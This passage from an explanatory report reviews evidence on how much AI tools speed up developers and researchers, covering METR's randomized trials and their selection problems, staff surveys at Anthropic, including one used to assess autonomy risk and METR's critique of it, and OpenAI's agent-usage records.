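Participants have also criticized the trial. One held back some important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and some large, open-ended tasks because they were hard to define in advance. AI might have saved more time on the tasks left out. Another wrote that the screen recording kept him unusually focused. He also pointed out that the developers worked on one task at a time, so the trial could not measure the effect of running several agents in parallel and reviewing each one's code while the others work.

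Some readers objected that paying developers by the hour rewards slow work. It does, but the rate was the same with and without AI, so it would bias the comparison only if developers deliberately worked more slowly on the tasks that allowed AI than on those that didn't.

Becker and colleagues also caution that their evidence doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, that it fails to help in other fields, or that better ways of using the same tools wouldn't have produced a speedup. They expected AI to do better in small new projects and unfamiliar code, and thought future models might well speed up these same developers.

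The trial measured software maintenance, not AI research, and it used the tools of early 2025, so its 19% slowdown should not be used as an estimate for current agents. Forty of the tasks came from four of the named repositories that contain machine learning software, but fixing a bug in a software library is different from designing an experiment or deciding whether to believe its result. Research code is also often new and soon discarded, and METR expected AI to help more under those conditions.

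The result was also soon out of date. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in July, more capable models had replaced the ones they used. METR ran another study in late 2025, but so many developers were reluctant to work without AI that it considered the new estimate unreliable.

The gap between what the developers believed and what the study measured matters more for judging later evidence. It shows that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. It doesn't show that people always overestimate the benefit, or how much they would overestimate it with a tool that does make them faster.

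### Other randomized trials

An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, had found that developers using it finished a programming task 56% faster (confidence interval 21% to 89%). *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference from METR's result to the complexity of the tasks. That is plausible, since everyone in the Copilot trial did the same small, self-contained task, writing a basic web server. Becker and his colleagues add that the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. But the two trials also differed in their participants and tools, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap came from the tasks.

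*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, a 2026 study of coding agents on GitHub, describes all earlier research as evidence on first-generation tools, which complete code or answer questions. That description doesn't quite fit METR's trial, where developers used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI. However, they supervised those agents closely, and current agents can work alone for much longer.

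The most relevant later trial, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), measured how long people took to reproduce one result from a published paper using the original code and data. Five evaluators each attempted ten papers from a set of 20 in machine learning and social science. They did five with a current style of agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in Codex, and five without AI. At least one evaluator attempted each paper with the agent and another without it, so the comparison covered the same papers as well as the same people.

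The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent. This probably understates the difference, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. The p-value was about 0.002, so the result meets the stricter standard for significance. Fifty sessions were enough to detect the effect because it was so large.

In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after the evaluator started it. Most of the uplift on these tasks therefore came from autonomy. The speedup in the evaluators' own working time could also have been greater than 2.11x, because the trial compared the lengths of whole sessions and a person can do something else while an agent works.

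Reproducing a known result is a narrow part of research. The evaluators didn't have to choose a question or design an experiment. The study only included papers that used Python or R and were estimated to need less than 45 minutes of computing. All five evaluators also co-authored the study and knew when they were using AI. Nadgir and colleagues had no independently verified answers to check the reproductions against, so they measured how fast people finished but didn't establish whether the work was equally good. The trial is good evidence of a large speedup on this task, but we can't use it to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole.

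A larger trial on researchers is under way. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) announced in May that it would test how access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, affects research productivity. According to a recruitment notice from MIT, half the participants would get access for two months. No results appear to be available yet. A survey of 1,260 social scientists before the experiment shows why the trial needs randomization. Those who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but the survey found no evidence that they had submitted more new papers to journals. Anthropic warns that the early adopters may already have been more productive before they used the agents.

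Another trial, which ended in August 2026, may show how the benefit changes with the strength of the model. The registration for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* describes a one-day test at a large Indian IT company, with employees randomly assigned to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one. Participants add features to an internal application whose code has never been online, so the models could not have seen it in training. Hidden tests grade the code, which should make it possible to tell whether people worked faster or were just careless. This trial also has no published results yet.

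## When participants will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to measure how newer AI tools affected developers' speed. It kept the first trial's basic design, randomizing tasks instead of people. Ten of the 57 developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 were new, some of them from smaller and younger projects. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR collected data on more than 800 of their tasks in 143 repositories. It paid them $50 an hour, a third of the first trial's rate.

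With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. When they are pooled, the time saving is about 6%.

The returning developers came from a group that AI had slowed by 19%. If the two trials were independent, chance alone would produce a swing that large only about 2% of the time, so the result is some evidence that the tools had improved. But only ten of the original 16 developers took part, and those ten were not a random sample.

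When METR published these figures in February 2026, it called them an unreliable signal and probably a lower bound on the true speedup. METR concluded from its interviews that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but considered the trial very weak evidence of how much more. A larger speedup should make a trial easier to run, since a few dozen tasks are enough to detect a halving of task time, but METR found that it also makes people less willing to be in the group without AI.

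### How the comparison broke down

METR had more trouble recruiting developers during 2025 as they took up coding agents. A growing share said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them for tasks of their own choosing. One developer from the first trial, asked to return, was "torn" between helping with the research and using AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, even though METR paid by the hour and doing such a task by hand would have earned about $1,000 instead of $100. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

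The problem began on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant who had held back daunting tasks also wrote that he could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe this of the newer models.

Lower pay probably contributed to the refusals, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Because the pay and the tools changed together, METR can't tell how many people another $100 an hour would have kept.

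These refusals don't prove that AI saves time. People may refuse to give up AI because they enjoy it or because they overrate it, as developers did in the first trial. METR's case for a lower bound therefore depends on developers being at least roughly right about which tasks AI helps with. The first trial gives some support for this, since AI slowed developers down less on tasks where they expected it to save more time.

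People who refuse to join or withhold tasks do so before the coin flip. This changes which people and tasks the estimate describes, but the comparison between the remaining tasks is still fair. Losing tasks after the coin flip is worse, because the remaining tasks with AI are then no longer similar to those without it. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

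Suppose AI had no effect on speed, and that half of all tasks took one hour and the other half took four. If developers abandoned half of the four-hour tasks whenever they couldn't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI would be shorter on average. In a simple comparison, AI would then appear to make work 26% slower. Adjusting for developers' forecasts would remove much of this error, but only if they had foreseen which tasks would be long.

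Developers also told METR that their finished work differed when they used AI. They might write more or less documentation, or more or fewer tests, and the code might be better or worse. METR doesn't report the overall direction of these differences. Completion times understate AI's benefit if it led developers to write more tests, and overstate it if it led them to accept worse code.

The time spent on a task also became hard to measure. Suppose a task would take a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes briefing it, works on something unrelated for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 15 minutes reviewing its code. The agent cuts the time by 58% if we count only the 25 minutes the developer spent on the task, but increases it by 25% if we count all 75 minutes from start to finish. Several developers found it hard to say which minutes belonged to which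 task, and the problem gets worse as people run more agents at once.

METR judged these later problems less severe than the loss of people and tasks. Some developers also chose different kinds of work when they had agents, so even an accurate measure of time saved in the trial might not match AI's value in their ordinary work.

### What the missing tasks do to an estimate

Suppose AI cuts the time for 60% of a developer's tasks by 5%, and for the other 40% by 80%. METR's regression works in logarithms, so its average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios of times instead of adding them:

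average time ratio = 0.95^0.6 × 0.20^0.4 ≈ 0.51

The true average saving is therefore about 49%. Now suppose the developer withholds three quarters of the tasks where AI would save the most. Of every 100 original tasks, 60 of the first kind and 10 of the second remain, so the weights become six sevenths and one seventh:

average time ratio = 0.95^(6/7) × 0.20^(1/7) ≈ 0.76

The trial reports a saving of 24%, about half the true figure, even though the randomization worked perfectly.

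Developers who refuse to join can make this worse. Suppose the 40% is an average over two equally large groups of developers, and AI greatly speeds up 60% of the first group's tasks and 20% of the second's. If the first group declines to take part and the second withholds tasks as before, the reported saving falls to 13%.

| Tasks in the trial | Share that AI speeds up greatly | Reported saving | Speed multiplier |
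|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks from all developers | 40% | 49% | 2.0x |
| Three quarters of the greatly sped-up tasks withheld | 14% | 24% | 1.3x |
| The same, and the developers AI helps most decline | 6% | 13% | 1.2x |

Recruiting more developers of the same kind wouldn't correct any of these figures. It would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

The example is deliberately extreme. METR believes that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. But its survey asked developers whether they had withheld any tasks, which doesn't show what share they withheld.

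### What the surviving data can and cannot recover

An outside analyst used METR's published data to estimate how much the effect of AI varied, and found an overall time saving of about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a separate model that let the effect differ between people, the largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

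These figures weakly support the idea that AI helps more on the tasks developers would least like to do without it. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, partly because a higher threshold gave a bigger contrast, and published no confidence intervals. The model for individual developers also pulls extreme estimates toward the average, so some participants may have gained more than 25%.

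The analyst then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the cases in the data where AI helped most. This gave a saving of about 20%. The analyst warned that the adjustment couldn't truly correct for the missing cases because nobody had measured them.

METR's observed 6% would also correspond to a true saving of about 20% if only a tenth of tasks were missing but AI would have cut their time by 80%. If a fifth were missing, the true saving would be about 31%. METR's data can't distinguish between these cases because developers never submitted the tasks needed to tell them apart.

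### Shorter trials, or giving people AI for everything or nothing

METR's February post proposed several ways around the problem. The smallest change would be to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Someone who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days, and a short trial makes it easier to check that participants finish the tasks they start. But participants could also more easily put off a dreaded task until the trial is over, so METR would still need a rule about which tasks they must include.

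A few days may also be too short to measure AI's benefit accurately. People who have worked with agents for a year may be out of practice at working without them, so taking AI away for three days could measure the disruption of losing it, which may be larger than the benefit of having it. A comparison this short would also miss the gains from reorganizing a whole month's work around agents, which would lower the estimate.

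METR could also randomize people, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have much less reason to keep particular tasks out of the trial. METR could count what each person finishes over several weeks, without having to divide their time among several agents running at once. But the trial would have to be much larger, and half the participants would have to give up AI completely. Some people would refuse to join, and others would leave after being assigned to the group without AI, so those who stayed in that group would no longer be comparable with the other group.

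Anthropic's planned trial with social scientists reduces the risk that people will refuse to take part by giving half the participants a coding agent instead of taking one away. This works where many people haven't yet adopted agents. It is much less promising at the leading AI companies, where the people whose uplift matters most already use agents every day.

### Setting everyone the same task

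If the experimenter chooses the tasks, participants can't withhold the ones they would hate to do by hand. The experimenter can also decide in advance how to score the work, so differences in quality no longer distort the times. But the work becomes less realistic. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, describes this trade-off in earlier research, where controlled tasks vary in how closely they resemble real work and studies that let developers bring their own tasks have been small.

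METR tried this approach in a pilot it reported on November 30, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, so the task is part of AI research, unlike most of the open-source tasks. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

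This design avoids several of the earlier failures. Nobody had to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit, and METR counted only active human time, so waiting for an agent didn't inflate the total. But everyone had AI, so the 1.8x measures the advantage of one model over another, not the uplift over working without AI. The pilot also had to compare different people, and results from a single task are weak evidence about the rest of research.

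In principle, a study could chain such comparisons back to no AI, comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 with something older, and so on. Multiplying the speedups together would give the total speedup, but it would also compound their errors. If four comparisons were each accurate to within a factor of 1.4, and their errors were independent, the total would be accurate only to within a factor of about 2. The last comparison would still need people willing to work without AI.

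*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) made the same substitution, comparing a coding agent with a chatbot instead of with unaided work. In this trial, 59 computer science students at two American colleges were more productive with the agent but understood the resulting code less well, which made it harder for them to extend in a second task. A trial that ended after the first task would not have measured that difficulty. The students received course credit and hadn't spent years on the codebase, so the result doesn't transfer easily to experienced researchers.

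Researchers can still run a fixed-task trial with a group that has no AI. Nadgir and colleagues did this when they timed people reproducing published results, but their evaluators were also co-authors, which gave them an unusual reason to put up with a few hours without AI. METR needed much more from its participants, who had less stake in the result. METR's research notes through the end of November list no other productivity trial, so the February estimate remains its latest comparison of developers with and without AI.

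### Observing people who already have AI

Observational studies avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI. They compare people, companies or dates that already differ in AI use, and try to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other differences. This is difficult because, without randomization, AI use may be correlated with those other differences.

Occasionally an outside event forces people to stop using a tool. A US export-control directive withdrew Fable 5 from all customers for 19 days in June 2026, after it had been available for only three days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to compare 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8. The analysis assumes that, without the suspension, both groups' results would have changed in the same way over those weeks.

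Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that projects accepted within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the study found no clear effect. Nobody in the study could opt out of losing Fable 5, but most switched to Opus 4.8, so the suspension compared two strong models, much as METR's pilot did. Hua also cites studies of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which come closer to comparing AI with no AI.

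The small effect doesn't contradict METR's 1.8x. Before Fable 5 came out, projects accepted about 93% of these developers' pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the code also approved it in 95% of merges. A developer could have finished the same work in half the time without changing the acceptance rate.

Researchers can also use the fact that companies adopt AI at different times, comparing early adopters with companies that have not yet adopted it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applied this method to 718 companies and 300 million work records. Coding productivity rose after companies adopted agents, but the gain did not fully carry over into finished software, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that timed only the writing of code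 would have missed that delay. However, companies choose when to adopt, and early adopters may already have been improving faster. The method will also lack a comparison group once nearly every company has adopted agents.

Estimates of this kind also vary widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* reviews studies that infer AI use from traces left in public code. Their results range from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests, and some of the studies found large early gains that faded within months.

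METR's earlier estimate from its own staff's AI sessions also needed no control group. A language model estimated how long the tasks in 5,305 sessions would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR considered this a cheaper alternative to a trial, but it uses a model's estimates instead of measured human times.

### Replacing the control group with tests or questions

METR's remaining proposals don't try to observe people without AI. Tests of agents working alone need no volunteers, but they don't measure how much AI helps researchers. These tests also have measurement problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities of AI agents most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

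Questionnaires can reach the people who refused to join the trial, including those who rely on AI most, but their answers are still guesses. In a later survey of technical workers, from May, METR (2026) asked how much money people would want in return for giving up their AI tools, and compared this with what they said they spent on them. The answers could show how strongly someone would resist joining a control group, but not how much of the price reflects time saved and how much reflects a dislike of doing the work by hand.

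## Asking researchers how much AI helps them

Because people answering a survey have to guess the counterfactual, their answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

### Four ways to ask

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed technical workers about their gains from AI. Three of its questions were about the value of their work, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and one was about speed. The researcher who used AI to add eight minor dashboards to her usual week, making it worth 1.3 times as much, should report a larger gain in speed than in value.

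| What METR asked people to estimate | Her correct answer | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | 1.3 months | She may time the dashboards instead of asking what else she could have done |
| Copies of themselves, without AI, that their team would need to replace them | 1.3 copies | Several people have to coordinate, so the number may exceed the gain in value |
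| Fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI | 77% | She has to work backward from the gain |
| How long the same tasks would have taken without AI | 3 times as long | It counts dashboards she would never have built by hand |

If people answered consistently, their answer in months would be close to one divided by their answer as a fraction, but the two differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because dividing work among several people is inefficient, but it wasn't clearly higher. Respondents disagreed about which value question was most intuitive, although METR got broadly similar results when it used each person's preferred version.

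METR prefers the value questions because value is closer to what a person contributes to AI progress. But value is harder to think about, and METR's impression is that people often think in terms of speed instead. It suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys did this by estimating how long their current tasks would have taken without AI.

### What 349 technical workers answered

METR's 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question, and the median reported gain in speed was 3x. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, and was surprised that the gap wasn't wider.

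One of the value questions also covered the year before and the year ahead. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is suspect because METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, since the survey covered different people doing different work. But 1.3x is also close to the speedup that developers in the trial wrongly believed they had.

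METR checked the answers for signs of carelessness, such as working hours that added up to 150% or more, or longer experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents. Only about a third of respondents showed none of these signs, but most of METR's main results hardly changed when it made the filter stricter or looser. The median for speed changed more. These checks can show that people hold a fairly stable belief about AI, but not that the belief is correct.

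METR also tried to check the answers against what people would pay. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a large productivity gain. But some offered more than their entire estimated pay. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when staff produce more.

METR reviewed the claims of the seven people who reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions, and doubted most of them. It could see public results from two of the people, and was confident that both had overstated the change in value. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity more than in value. It had too little information about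 the other two.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, but the survey results don't show which is correct. If the first is correct, telling people about the bias before they answer could reduce it.

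The sample is a bigger problem than careless answers. METR found participants mostly through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's professional contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Suppose a fifth of the people on a mailing list have gained 4x from AI and the rest have gained 1.5x. If 6% of the first group and 1% of the second respond, the overall response rate is 2% and the median answer is 4x, even though most people on the list gained only 1.5x. Nobody knows whether METR's sample is skewed, or in which direction.

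METR also spent about $49,000 paying survey participants, two-thirds of what it paid developers for the tasks in its 2025 trial. It paid about 70% of participants, at an average of $200.

### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

An AI company can reach its own researchers much more easily. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with it as without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

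That condition should exclude dashboards and other work that people take on only because AI makes it easy, but respondents may not have applied it. Anthropic cautioned that many may not have thought carefully about the definition or about possible biases, and it expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. It still found the overall claim plausible.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity and offered a more exact definition. By this definition, AI makes staff 4x more productive if Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could each work four hours for every hour they work now, without burning out. Few employees could judge this for the whole company, but an executive who decides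 how much to spend on salaries and computers might have a useful opinion.

Averaging individual answers also doesn't give the company's overall speedup, because Amdahl's law applies to people as well as tasks. If two people each do half of a project, one after the other, and AI makes one 8 times as fast and the other 1.3 times as fast, their average speedup is 4.65x, but the project finishes only 2.2 times as fast.

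The choice of average can affect a productivity estimate almost as much as the model does. In Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, estimates of the productivity multiplier ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.5x and a median of 2x. In the LessWrong discussion of Redwood's post, one contributor compared the mean with the 4x for Mythos Preview and calculated that the newer model was 59% better for productivity. Comparing the medians would make it twice as good. Neither comparison is reliable, because the two surveys sampled different people. Anthropic deliberately included people outside its heaviest users in the Opus 4.6 survey, and noted that earlier surveys of heavy users had produced higher estimates.

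With 130 people, chance is a fairly small source of error. If their answers varied about as much as those of the 16, a result of 4x would have a 95% interval of roughly 3.6x to 4.5x, while a result of 2x from 16 people would have one of about 1.4x to 2.8x. These intervals account only for chance in who answered. There is more doubt about what people thought the question meant and how well they could judge the answer.

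Anthropic's questionnaires have had other weaknesses. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, recruiting them through internal channels and direct outreach. Its *Claude at Work Survey*, a staff questionnaire from that year, starts by asking for the respondent's name. People may hesitate to tell their employer, under their own names, that its product is of little use to them or could do most of their job. The questionnaire also asks respondents what share of their work involved AI twelve months earlier, with answers in bands of 20 percentage points. A rise from 21% to 39% would therefore not show up, while a rise from 19% to 21% would move the respondent up a band.

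### Using a survey to rule out autonomy

Researchers can draw on work they have done when asked how much AI helps them. Anthropic has also asked staff whether a model could do a colleague's job by itself, which is harder to answer from experience because few of them have probably tried it.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model did so well on most of the company's automated research tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether there was more than a 50% chance that, within three months, better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

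Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, since several had given answers that seemed to conflict, such as saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

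Because only those five were contacted, the count could only fall. Some of the eleven may also have misunderstood the question, or might have become less confident in their answers after a conversation. The original answers were also less reassuring than the final count. If the 16 had been a random sample, five positive answers would be consistent with about 14% to 56% of technical staff thinking the model was, or would soon be, able to replace an entry-level researcher.

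Anthropic later gave METR the list of questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the survey in detail. The most serious problem with the questionnaire was that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent had thought there was a 40% chance that the model would reach the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed it would.

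METR also doubted that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, let alone how good a model might become with tools that nobody had built yet. It considered the other faults minor. The sample of sixteen people was small. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that the company would use it to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the crucial question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries.

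One of the five never told Anthropic that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic argued that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and said it would be more accurate to report fifteen answers below 50% and one person who hadn't directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without such evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It also objected that the survey's main question didn't cover the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic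 could have vetoed publication of the review, but METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions.

Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people for Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in April, reports that one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

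Five of 18 is almost the same share as the original five of 16, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a striking leap over Opus 4.6. Perhaps the leap didn't bring the model much closer to replacing a researcher, but samples this small could easily miss a large change in opinion. Anthropic gave the second survey less weight and based its judgment mainly on extensive daily use of the model and conversations with employees.

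The system card for the next model, Opus 4.7, included a more extensive staff survey about Mythos Preview. It broke the job into parts, such as week-long tasks with a clear scope and those with an ambiguous goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, described an "extreme gap" between what staff thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months. Staff were almost evenly divided on the ambiguous tasks, and most didn't expect a full replacement. These answers are more informative than a single verdict on the whole job because they separate observed ability from a forecast and show which parts staff expect to remain difficult.

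### A checklist for a credible survey

A company could avoid most of these problems without making its survey much more expensive.

- **Write out the comparison.** Name the model, the month and the alternative, which might be no AI at all or last year's tools. State whether people should count work they would otherwise have skipped.
- **Ask about value in at least two ways, and about speed separately.** People who have already given a speed are less likely to offer it again as their answer about value. If the value answers disagree, publish all of them.
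- **Choose the people before asking for volunteers.** Draw names at random from each team, and report how many refused. Heavy users know the model best, but they may also have the work that is easiest to automate, so report their answers separately and state how long each group had used the model.
- **Include managers and staff who study productivity.** METR recommends giving them priority because they are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth its cost. They may be no better at imagining the counterfactual, so compare their answers with those of the people they manage.
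- **Protect respondents.** Someone outside the management chain can replace names with codes, so that the company can survey the same people again without managers learning who said what.
- **Let people enter a number.** If the survey has to use fixed options for a dangerous capability, include one for less than 1%, as METR suggests.
- **Separate the present from the future.** Ask what the model can do now, then ask for a forecast with a date. When the date arrives, check the forecast.
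- **Use neutral wording, and keep the form short.** Many of METR's participants complained of fatigue.
- **Follow up without regard to the answer.** Put the same questions to everyone, or to a random selection, and publish the results from before and after.
- **Check claims against the work.** Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than people had first thought. Checking only the largest claims will tend to lower the average, so check some modest ones too.
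- **Compare answers with records from the same people.** METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper bound on a person's true uplift. A survey answer well above that bound needs an explanation.
- **Decide in advance what the result will mean.** Anthropic had no fixed cutoff for its survey of 16. Choosing one before seeing the answers would have made the decision easier for outsiders to judge.

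### Why surveys are still worth running

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. A company can question its whole research staff in a week, including people whose work would be hard to turn into a test. Surveys can be expensive for outsiders, as METR's payments show, but a company needs little more than an hour of each person's time.

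Surveys can also collect information that doesn't depend on guessing a counterfactual. The 16 people at Anthropic reported seeing Opus 4.6 struggle to revise plans when it got new information, miss the effects of changes that its tests didn't cover, and have trouble keeping track of large codebases. These reports don't measure autonomy, but a company can use them to decide which tests to build next.

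If people overstate uplift by about the same factor each time, repeated surveys can still track how it changes. Someone who always doubles the true gain would report 3x when it is 1.5x and 4x when it is 2x, so the reported increase of a third would be right. But publicity about AI could make people overstate it more, which would look like faster improvement. Partly for this reason, METR wants to survey the same people again and compare the gain they forecast for 2027 with the gain they report then.

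An upward bias does less harm when a company wants to show that uplift is below some level. Anthropic used its 4x figure this way in April. It estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times further to double the pace of progress, which implies about 40x, well above the 7x to 16x in the earlier illustrative calculations. If 4x is an overestimate, the company is even further from that threshold. The same poll would be poor evidence that a threshold had been reached, because respondents' optimism would then bias the result toward that conclusion.

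## Reading usage records and output counts

A company that doubts its researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them can look at its own records. Telemetry covers nearly everyone, costs little to collect and doesn't require anyone to imagine a month without AI. But it mostly measures activity. Spending and agent hours are inputs to research, and a company can double both without learning anything new. Counts of code and experiments are closer to measuring results, and AI's success on the tasks researchers give it is closer still. A company can also estimate how much of its research AI leads, which is the most direct measure of who is doing the work.

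In its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and lists lines of code and experiments among the outputs. Researchers do produce both, but the code may be discarded and the experiments may yield nothing useful.

### Spending and agent hours

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculates these figures from the prices it charges outside customers, so they don't show what the agents cost the company. It also measures agent workdays by dividing the total time agents spend running by eight hours. In mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June there had been fewer than one.

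By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to EconoTimes. Agents were then running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

An agent that takes twice as long on the same job adds twice as much to this total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The comparison with human labor is also imprecise because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its records also miss some agent use because the tools change so quickly.

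Dollar figures also depend on prices. A researcher who moves the same work to a model that costs twice as much doubles her recorded spending. The median rose 62% between September and October, and OpenAI says that more expensive models and changes in how agents behave may explain part of such increases. In October, the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, so a tenth of researchers used more than that. This figure values usage at list prices and is not the amount billed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes researchers as "burning up to $23,000 a day", which makes the figure sound like a maximum and like money actually spent.

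Counting tokens avoids the problem of prices, but the counts still change when people switch tools. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports a 32-fold increase for customer support. Staff were moving from chatbots to agents, which generate much more text for each request, so these increases don't measure how much more work they did.

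OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents, which says more about value than spending does. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, for three months of access to frontier agents. If these are the largest cuts people would accept, the agents exactly make up for each cut. In the Cobb-Douglas function used earlier, with a labor exponent *a* and a team whose output agents multiply by *m*, this means:

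*m* × 0.6^*a* = 1 and *m* × 0.7^(1 − *a*) = 1

The solution is an exponent of about 0.41 and a multiplier of about 1.23. The median answers imply that agents raise a team's research output by about 23%, the same gain as having 1.67 times the staff. The answers are still guesses about a counterfactual, and combining two medians is crude. But they show how a team could value its agents highly while getting much less extra research than one might expect from the growth in spending.

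### Merged code

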